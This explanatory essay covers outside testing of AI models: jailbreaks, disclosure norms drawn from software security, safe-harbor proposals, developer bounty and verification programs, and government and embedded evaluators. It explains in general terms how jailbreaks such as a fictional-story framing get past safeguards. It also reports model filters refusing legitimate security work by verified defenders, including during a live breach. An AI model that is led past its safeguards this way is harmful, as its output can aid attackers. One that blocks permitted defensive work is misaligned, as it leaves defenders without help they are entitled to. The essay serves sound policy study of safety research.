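# Testing AI models from outside: access for red-teamers, disclosure of jailbreaks, and legal protection

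## Background: how outsiders test AI models and what they inherited from software security

Large AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, but their developers try to stop them from answering some, such as how to break into a hospital's network. People outside these companies look for ways around the safeguards. Criminals do this to misuse the models, and researchers do it to find weaknesses before criminals can, a practice called red teaming. There are no settled rules on who may test, what testers risk, whom they should tell about a finding or how much of it they should publish. Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from software security, where people had a similar dispute a generation earlier.

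### Jailbreaks

A model's developer is the company that builds it and offers it to users. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Developers create some safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards are separate from the model. For example, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked.

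Suppose a developer builds a model for a guild of magicians and trains it never to explain a trick. When a user asks how to make a coin vanish, the model refuses. The user then asks for a short story in which an old magician teaches the coin trick to his apprentice, and the model writes a story that includes the method. Asking for the story is a jailbreak. If the same approach also got the model to reveal every other trick, along with the guild's accounts and membership list, it would be a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that defeats the safeguards across many different forbidden requests.

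In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution and that is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

The definition of a universal jailbreak varies between organizations. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 defines it as a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. The institute, a British government body, had found one in every system it tested, though its experts needed more and more time for certain models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from June 2026, reported thousands of hours of red teaming on that model without a universal jailbreak, but it used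 the term for a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The two findings do not conflict, because they concern different models and definitions. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks.

### Who tests, and with what access

A researcher who wants to test a word processor can buy a copy, install it on a spare machine and take it apart without the maker knowing. The leading AI models run on their developers' servers, where a tester signs in, sends text and gets text back. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which accompanied an open letter to developers, points out that this gives developers more control than earlier internet companies had. People can use a search engine without an account, and anyone can read many social media posts, but a chatbot's answers reach only the user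 who asked. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a filter on the input, the model itself or the interface around it stopped a request.

The account's terms of service are a contract that includes a usage policy listing forbidden uses. To test whether a model will produce forbidden text, a tester has to ask for it, which can break the policy. The developer can then close the account, ending the testing. Models with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are the exception, because testers can run them on their own machines.

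The developer's own staff have the most access to a model. They can test it before release, inspect its internals and compare versions, but they work for the company whose product they are judging.

Developers also select or hire outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists as examples the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. Some of these testers see more than customers do, but the developer decides whether to grant access before launch, and that access has rarely begun more than a few weeks ahead. Anthropic credits its internal teams, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations with red-teaming Fable 5 before its release.

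An independent tester has no job, contract or invitation from the developer, and tests the model after release. Many are academics; others are journalists or hobbyists. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* They ask whether evaluators can use their own judgement and report findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider, and whether they can repeat and sustain their tests over time. A tester who has no ties to the developer but could lose access at any time meets only part of that standard.

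### How software security settled its quarrel

In the 1990s, researchers who found security flaws in commercial software disagreed about what to do with them. Supporters of full disclosure published all the details immediately, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq. They argued that users had a right to protect themselves and that vendors, the companies selling the software, fixed little without public pressure. Their opponents wanted flaws kept secret until a fix existed, because published details help attackers as much as users.

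Coordinated disclosure became the accepted compromise. The finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded body that has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and vendors since 1988, was one of the main organizations that shaped this practice. In October 2000, it announced on Bugtraq that it would publish each vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the working code that shows how to use a vulnerability.

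CERT/CC still uses the 45-day deadline, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication when attackers are already using a flaw and later publication when the remedy requires changing a technical standard. The policy also contains an argument against each of the old camps. Permanent secrecy fails because finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel driven to go public to make the vendor act. A shorter deadline would not realistically help, in CERT/CC's view, because 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet.

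Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the better-known deadline. In early 2020, according to Security Magazine, the team counted 97.7% of its reports as fixed within the deadline. That rate is high, but it covers only Project Zero's own reports, and there is no comparison with vendors who faced no deadline. From 2021, if a flaw was fixed on time, the team waited up to 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users could install it first.

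AI has since changed this trade-off. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets that once yielded a few a year, and that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team therefore dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. It now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and will cut the delay to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The cuts are gradual because vendors warned that some companies might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline.

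Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. It shortens the company's own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic argues that the old norms assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that two finders rarely discovered the same bug. The new window applies to bugs that Anthropic reports in other organisations' software, not to jailbreaks that outsiders find in Claude.

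A set of standard tools developed around the deadlines. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how outsiders may test an organisation's systems and report what they find. A bug bounty pays for reports that meet its rules. A safe harbor clause promises that the organisation will not take legal action over good-faith research. HackerOne, which runs such programs for clients and so benefits from their spread, says organisations need the clause because many anti-hacking laws are old and broad enough to apply to honest researchers. It offers a separate clause for AI research, which covers probing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safety measures. New programs get the ordinary clause by default, but their owners have to turn on the AI clause.

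Some of this is now law. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a 2016 French provision that protects people who report a flaw in good faith, if they report it only to the state's cybersecurity agency. It also lists an EU rule that requires makers of connected products to have a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027.

On 19 May 2022 (Marañon 2022, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases*), the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking statute. The department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* requires that good-faith researchers access a computer only to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also design the work to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make that class of device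 or service, or the people who rely on it, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, whatever the finder calls it. How much protection an instruction to prosecutors gives is a separate legal question. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues extend the definition beyond security to cover drawing out any behaviour that a developer's usage policy normally forbids.

### One bug, from discovery to publication

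Suppose a photo viewer crashes when it opens a damaged image, and a researcher works out that a specially made image would let a stranger run programs on the victim's computer. She writes down the version and the steps that reproduce the crash, and sends her report to the address in the vendor's disclosure policy. The vendor's engineers reproduce the crash, rate the flaw's severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), find the faulty lines and write a patch.

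If the vendor does not answer, the researcher can go to CERT/CC. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor themselves. They start planning publication 45 days after their first attempt. During this process the bug gets a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that lets everyone know they are discussing the same flaw. The vendor assigns it if it has the authority; otherwise CERT/CC can.

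A patch protects users only once it reaches their machines. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an early delay that outsiders tend to overlook. If the faulty code is in a component that other companies build into their products, each company has to adopt the fix before its customers can install it. On the agreed date, the researcher and the vendor publish what was wrong and which versions it affected. The CVE record goes public, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds an entry. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to a finder who keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

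### Where a jailbreak may leave that path

Suppose the same researcher finds a jailbreak. She may already be in trouble, because she found it through an account and may have broken the terms of service. Specialists also disagree about whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. A model that writes a story on request is doing its ordinary job, so the fault is less obvious than in a photo viewer that runs a stranger's program.

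Reporting may also be harder. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to report a "flaw", its broader term for behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability program. A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, and then the finder has to notify each developer separately.

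Developers have no agreed scale for rating the reports they receive. Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in 2026, with breadth as one of its four measures. Fixing a jailbreak may also differ from patching software. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Some jailbreaks may have no near-term fix, and the draft scale allows for this. Unlike the maker of the photo viewer, the developer can change a model on its own servers for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update.

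CERT/CC could publish a description of a software flaw without the exploit, but the text that proves a jailbreak works may itself be the exploit. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers differed widely on whether to warn the developer first and whether to release their prompts at all.

People disagree about three questions of principle. The first is whether developers owe independent testers a promise not to close their accounts or sue them over good-faith research. The second is whether developers should choose who tests their models for dangerous behaviour or leave that work open to anyone who does it in good faith. The third is whether a tester who finds a working attack should publish it in full or withhold the parts that others could reuse.

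## The case for protecting independent testers

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues made the fullest argument for guaranteed protection. They asked developers to promise voluntarily not to sue people or close their accounts over good-faith research. The paper had 23 authors, most of them at American universities. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published the post that launched an accompanying open letter, which researchers, practitioners and advocates from several disciplines signed.

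The authors wrote partly from experience, and their account of the obstacles to testing comes from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues. They admit that this sample is skewed because it leaves out anyone whom the risks had put off doing safety research.

### Why developers' own testing falls short

By early 2024, outside researchers had found weaknesses in AI models that remained after whatever tests the developers ran before release. Some showed that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data. Others showed that customers could remove safeguards through fine-tuning, the extra training that some developers offer as a service.

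Longpre and colleagues argue that a company's safety team may be too small and too uniform to think of everything the public will try. ChatGPT alone had more than 100 million weekly users at the time. Companies also have a conflict of interest when they test their own products. They often published accounts of internal red teaming that nobody else could reproduce, so readers had to trust the firm whose product was under test. Longpre and colleagues quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which had joined a dozen other groups in arguing that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework".

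Developers can point to their existing programs for outside testers, but they choose who gets in. The authors describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application, and people without such contacts sometimes heard nothing back. This is hearsay, unsupported by acceptance rates, and the authors acknowledge that understaffed programs with long backlogs may explain some of the silence. Their stronger argument is that when a company has no duty to answer applicants or explain a rejection, nobody outside can tell whether it is turning away its critics.

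Uninvited researchers work under terms of service that forbid much of what they need to do. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers fear losing their accounts and their chances of a job at the companies they test. Longpre and his co-authors knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They believed the risk also led researchers to study the wrong problems, such as mild attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of images. Much of the research had focused on Meta's Llama models, which testers could download and attack without risking an account.

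Criminals ignore the terms anyway. The rules therefore weigh most on the people who would report what they found.

### The precedent of social media

Longpre and colleagues feared that AI companies would treat researchers as social media platforms had. Platforms had used their terms of service to control who could study them, and researchers had reported suspensions and cease-and-desist letters. Longpre and colleagues cite Facebook's decision in 2021 to disable the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied political advertising. They also cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X, some for fear that Elon Musk would sue them.

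AI developers have even more control over access than social media platforms did, so the aim was to protect testers before AI models caused harm as widespread as that from social media.

The comparison is imperfect. Much of the social media dispute was about collecting posts and other data, which raises privacy problems for the people who wrote them. Jailbreak testers seldom need anyone else's data, but their work can produce dangerous text. The remedy carries over best. In 2022, Abdo and colleagues, writing for the Knight Institute, proposed a safe harbor for platform research that depended on how researchers behaved rather than who they were, and the AI proposal adopts that principle.

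### The legal safe harbor

Two American laws worry testers most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without authorization or exceeds their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows lawsuits over bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. Courts must decide how far either law applies to jailbreaks, and that uncertainty may deter researchers who don't have a lawyer.

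Under the wording Longpre and colleagues drafted, a developer would treat good-faith research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and would not bring a DMCA claim over it. The developer would also waive, for that research only, the terms of service that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would take steps to make it known that she had acted in good faith.

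In return for protection, the researcher must test only the systems the developer has listed and promptly report what she finds. She must keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. She must not invade anyone's privacy, destroy data or disrupt the service. If a flaw exposes other people's data, she must stop, report it immediately and delete her copies. She does not have to follow the usage policy, so she may test for hate speech or misinformation.

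Most of this was familiar from software security, where several AI developers already offered a safe harbor. The paper's main complaint was that companies decided for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In 2024, both Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question.

Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Tagalog. She reports it, waits 90 days and publishes, and newspapers cover her findings the week the company launches its next model. If the company alone judges good faith, it can then decide that she had none. She cannot rule this out when she starts, so the company's promise to protect good-faith research is least useful to researchers whose findings would seriously embarrass it.

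Longpre and colleagues called removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. They wanted published rules instead, so that a researcher could show in court that she had followed them. HackerOne similarly advises its customers that when a company and a researcher disagree about good faith, they should look to common practice in security research. It adds that the company should not withdraw protection afterwards because of the disagreement.

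A company can waive only its own legal claims. It cannot prevent a criminal prosecution, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. The authors therefore also asked governments for clear guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to American policymakers, pointing out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but did not yet do so for AI safety research.

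### The technical safe harbor

Researchers who are never sued can still lose the accounts they need for their work. The technical safe harbor addresses this, though its wording is softer than the legal safe harbor's. A developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that good-faith researchers use, and would not restrict research for being against the company's interests. It would also run an access program with independent and timely review, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

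The wording is softer because this is harder to do. An honest tester and a criminal may type exactly the same request, and the developer's monitoring captures only the request. Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways to distinguish testers from criminals.

One proposal is to let trusted institutions vouch for accounts in advance. A developer would give access keys to a university or nonprofit, which would pass them to researchers it had checked. The developer could trace any misuse to the institution's keys, and the institution would be held responsible. Meta had already worked this way with the University of Michigan, which acted as an intermediary between the company and academics studying its users' data. The proposal suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot that shares computing resources with researchers, should help choose the institutions.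 It also acknowledges that a company could accept only a few partners and leave out the critical ones.

The alternative for companies unwilling to share control over access was an appeals process. The developer could still suspend accounts, but researchers could appeal under published criteria, ideally to an independent reviewer. The developer would also publish the outcomes, so that other researchers could see whether it was blocking legitimate work and pressure it.

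The paper's appendix combines the two. A researcher registers her project beforehand, giving her institution, her access key, the timeline and the forbidden topics she expects to touch. When monitoring flags an account, the developer checks for a registration and can suspend the account at once if there is none. If the project is registered, the developer checks that a recognised institution stands behind the researcher, that the forbidden requests fit her plan, and that she has not broken the disclosure rules. If the developer is still worried, it can suspend her, but it must give the institution its reasons, and she can appeal. The appendix suggests a time limit for appeals, such as 30 days.

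### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies in early 2024. The table shows the parts of that comparison most relevant to the two safe harbors.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons for enforcement | Heard appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research; from January 2024 also "academic model safety research" | Yes | No | Yes |
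| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No legal promise, but it allowed adversarial testing if testers reported the results | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

No company offered everything the authors wanted. Existing promises mainly covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account, and mostly did not protect a researcher who tricked a model into writing hate speech. The comparison covers only written policy, and the authors acknowledge that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax in practice.

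The authors credited their proposal with only one change, OpenAI's wider wording. OpenAI made the change in late January 2024, after seeing an early draft and before the open letter. The authors thought the new scope was still ambiguous. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research, and received no reply.

### Developers' policies since then

Anthropic's bug bounty policy, published on 7 May 2026, still gives the company the final and sole say over who acted in good faith, though Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows the rules. It promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that, in its sole determination, meet the policy. Jailbreaks are out of scope for the program, and Anthropic asks people to email them to a separate address, so it is unclear whether the legal promise covers someone who finds one. The policy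 contains no commitment about accounts.

Anthropic's rule on publication is also stricter than the one in the 2024 proposal. Researchers may not disclose a vulnerability, or even that one exists, until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Anthropic does set deadlines for other organisations when it reports flaws in their software.

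OpenAI now accepts more kinds of reports from outsiders, but it still mostly excludes jailbreaks. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as an attacker's text hijacking a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). This program also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them that researchers can apply to join. A flaw outside the listed categories may still earn a reward if it leads directly to user harm and has a definite fix. The announcement covers rewards and scope but does not mention lawsuits or suspensions. On a separate page, OpenAI welcomes hackers acting in good faith and leaves the detailed rules to its main bounty program.

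The wider industry shows a similar pattern. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of those that did not. But only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, and 96 had no reporting channel at all, so roughly one in five companies in the whole sample had a clause. The count may be a little low, because the researchers relied on subheadings and could have missed a promise elsewhere in a policy.

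A clause may also do little for jailbreak testers. Jailbreaks were eligible in only three of the 11 mentions that Piao and colleagues found. Google, one of nine companies they rated as active supporters of AI reports, rejected jailbreaks partly because each one affects only the user's own session.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. It is the closest thing so far to an industry version of the 2024 legal proposal, and HackerOne lists the memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre among the recommendations it drew on. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, said the framework was needed because the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security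 research did not necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI before offering its own framework.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its AI system's technical protections. It also gives them a limited exemption from terms of service that would restrict their research. If a third party sues a researcher, the company will, at the researcher's request, make known that the research was in good faith, provided it has the information. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. A researcher probably loses this protection if she withholds findings until someone pays her, takes sensitive data or copies the model to build a competing product.

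HackerOne's 2022 *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, written for ordinary software, protects people looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability". The AI version adds any "unintended outcome", which can include a model giving harmful advice while its software works exactly as designed. The 2024 paper found that this kind of case was unprotected.

The newer AI version is narrower in other ways. The 2022 version waives any conflicting term of service, without the AI version's qualifier "on a limited basis", and offers help against third-party lawsuits even if the researcher doesn't ask. The AI version covers research only if the researcher reports it to the company while the program is running. It also requires the research to mainly benefit the particular AI system or its users, whereas the 2022 version allows research that aims to improve the safety of a whole class of products or services.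 An artist who shows that an image generator copies other people's work helps people who may never use it, so a company could argue that her research does not qualify under the AI version.

HackerOne's text gives the company no right to decide alone what counts as good faith, so it meets the 2024 demand on that point. It does much less to protect accounts. An exemption from the terms of service removes one reason for a suspension, but the company does not promise to hear an appeal or restore access. HackerOne also tells customers that adopting a safe harbor does not change the scope of their programs, so a developer could adopt the AI version and still list jailbreaks as out of scope.

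There is little sign yet of which companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, but the launch announcement did not name any. It listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, which does not show that Anthropic had adopted the safe harbor, and in May 2026 the AI safe harbor field in the record for Anthropic's bounty program was blank. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment before its report on the launch was published.

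The 2022 version suggests that adoption could be slow. According to Computer Weekly, it began with three companies: Kayak, GitLab and Yahoo. About three and a half years after the launch, pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of 590 visible programs (29%) had it. That figure may be unreliable, because it comes from the maker of an automated hacking tool and the audit is dated five days before a rule change that it describes as already in force. The AI version may spread even more slowly because it is not the default for new programs.

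### Would attackers claim the same protection?

The main objection to protecting independent testers is that attackers would call themselves researchers. If a developer promises not to punish people who extract forbidden answers in good faith, anyone it catches can claim to have acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on the tester's conduct, which the developer or a court can examine afterwards. Someone who got a model to produce weapon-making instructions and told nobody would not be protected, because reporting is a condition. Neither would someone who broke the law along the way or published before the agreed date. Following Abdo and colleagues, they conclude that a safe harbor with these conditions does not enable additional misuse.

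This argument is convincing as far as lawsuits go. A criminal willing to break into a hospital's network will hardly hesitate to breach a contract. And a developer that gives up the right to sue honest researchers can still sue everyone else.

The reply is weaker for account suspensions. Suspending an account stops an attacker from asking more questions, whereas a review several weeks later can't take back the answers he has already received. If registered accounts get lighter treatment while someone checks their paperwork, an impostor can use that time. An attacker might also report a minor jailbreak to appear to be acting in good faith, while keeping a more serious jailbreak for himself. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from attackers is the central difficulty of the technical safe harbor, though they think it is tractable. They also write that their proposal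 needed to engage more with counterarguments and that its trade-offs deserved more empirical study.

Their combined design would keep out many impostors, because a recognised institution has to back each project, but it would also keep out some genuine testers. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, is listed on it without an institution. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended the account he used to research how its image generator copied existing work. Under the registration scheme, he would first have had to find a university or nonprofit willing to vouch for him.

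A plain appeals process would be open to people like Southen and would give an impostor much less to exploit, since every filter and suspension would stay in force until a reviewer decided otherwise. But an honest researcher would have no access to her account while she waited, perhaps for a month, and any project that depended on it would stop.

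## The case for letting developers choose who tests

An appeal can restore an honest researcher's account, but the developer has to judge her afterwards, from a record of what she typed. If the developer vets people first, it knows who they are before they send any requests. Supporters of vetting think this matters most in cybersecurity and biology, where an answer can be dangerous as soon as someone has it.

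### Checking people before they ask

Working exploit code helps an engineer confirm that a patch holds, but it also gives an attacker a way in. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of TechCrunch's reporting, uses this example to explain why developers struggle to filter requests for such code. According to *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI concluded that access should depend on who is using the tool.

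A blanket promise to good-faith researchers could also slow enforcement. Suppose someone spends an evening pressing a model for help with a dangerous virus. A developer that has made no such promise can close the account that night without asking why the user wanted to know. One that has made the promise would first have to consider whether the user is a researcher. The registration scheme that Longpre and colleagues proposed avoids much of this delay, but it still involves selecting researchers, a task it gives to universities and nonprofits.

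Successful tests also leave testers with dangerous material, such as a model's explanation of how to make a weapon. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it keeps this information from the public but shows it to chosen evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. The commercial reason is weaker, since keeping commercial information secret protects the company rather than the public.

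Choosing who tests a model can also give defenders time to prepare. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because it thought the model's coding and reasoning skills could reshape cybersecurity. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, this let them fix vulnerabilities before similar models became widely available or reached attackers.

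How much time this gains depends on how fast openly downloadable models improve. Lawfare noted that Kimi 2.5, a free model, came out in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was less capable, but experts were already using such models to speed up offensive work.

### How developers verify security professionals

Researcher access programs are the mildest form of selection. Academics apply with a project, and those accepted typically get free or cheaper use of a model that customers can already use. As Adan and colleagues note, this access is too limited for many rigorous audits. Developers also select testers through invitation-only bounties.

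The newer programs change what the model will do for approved people. Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 and divided it into three tiers in October (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*).

| Tier | Who can apply | What they may do | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters | Analyse malware, respond to incidents, find out which vulnerabilities are real and urgent | Two days |
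| Red Team Access | Organisations only, mainly penetration-testing firms and in-house red teams | Attack systems with the owner's permission and write exploits | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations with authority to test critical systems such as power grids | Run high-risk tests on those systems and research the most severe techniques | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

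An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A small firm without that or a similar credential must meet other requirements, including being at least a year old and having two certified testers. All three tiers now include the successors to Mythos Preview, so an independent researcher can apply for a kind of model that Anthropic reserved for a few organisations in April.

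Some uses are forbidden in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Anthropic normally keeps data on how members use the models, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its guide sets no rule on publication but permits independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure. Applicants must also accept separate program terms.

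These permissions cover attacks on other people's software. The guide does not mention attacks on Claude's own safeguards, and the usage policy still applies in full, so joining does not clearly give anyone permission to study jailbreaks.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the model OpenAI offered them, which refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse compiled programs without the source code. Individuals verify their identity, and companies apply for their teams. Members who provide further proof that they are defenders can request higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before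 Deploying New Models*.

Permitted work includes finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches, while writing exploits under controlled conditions requires a higher tier. OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse, but it expects them to reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards.

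Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic announced those models along with a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for people whose work runs into its biology restrictions. Approval for cybersecurity does not loosen those restrictions.

### Professionals whom the filters still refuse

Verification has not ended the refusals. In July 2026, security professionals complained that even after a developer had approved them, models might answer a request in full one day, give a shortened answer the next and refuse it after that. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said this hampers defenders because a suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice, and it is hard to confirm that the flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it.

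People outside the programs had more trouble. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components said the model stopped work as soon as it recognised a security task. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, told TechCrunch that just asking Claude Fable for secure code got him moved to a weaker model.

The most serious case came during a live attack in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was investigating a breach of its own systems, and its staff had to give a model the attacker's real commands and code, but the filters blocked the requests. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* reports that the team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and finished days of work in hours. Hugging Face then advised other defenders to have such a model ready in advance.

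Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said the restrictions push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese models. If so, developers can no longer observe the people they most want to verify, while attackers can download the same models. But refusals are only part of the reason for the switch. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense said his company prefers local models for finding and exploiting bugs because its material never leaves its own systems.

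The developers say their filters need refinement but that the checks should stay. Anthropic wants to block ransomware and mass data theft while still letting researchers do work that has both defensive and offensive uses. OpenAI says its program reduces refusals but keeps some filters. Approved users of Anthropic's program can report a wrongful block through a form, according to a September 2026 company email reproduced by Fintable (2026), though a form helps little during a breach.

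Approval can be quick, though. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its researcher was blocked in the morning and had Anthropic's approval by the afternoon. That speed helps honest applicants, but it also suggests that the lowest tier checks identity more than intent. None of these accounts gives a refusal rate, so they don't show how often verified people still get blocked.

### Government testers

Government institutes are natural candidates to run the most dangerous tests, since their staff already work for the state. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British institute's job as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced models are. The institute has built up its testing team since November 2023. Developers agree to let it and its US counterpart test some models before release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

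The institutes have discussed a middle course on publication. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute summarised its Canadian counterpart's argument for being as transparent as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons or insights into jailbreaks. Unwelcome findings could still be published under this approach, such as the British institute's report of universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

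An earlier American arrangement gave developers more control over the results. The US institute chose Scale AI, a private company, as an independent evaluator. Developers could have their models tested there and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale argued that this would encourage voluntary testing, but it also allowed developers to keep bad results from the government.

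### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, developers began inviting chosen evaluators into their offices. Anthropic gave six people from METR company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo sent six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls. Transluce agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had earlier asked assessors to give it time to fix the problems they found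 before publishing them.

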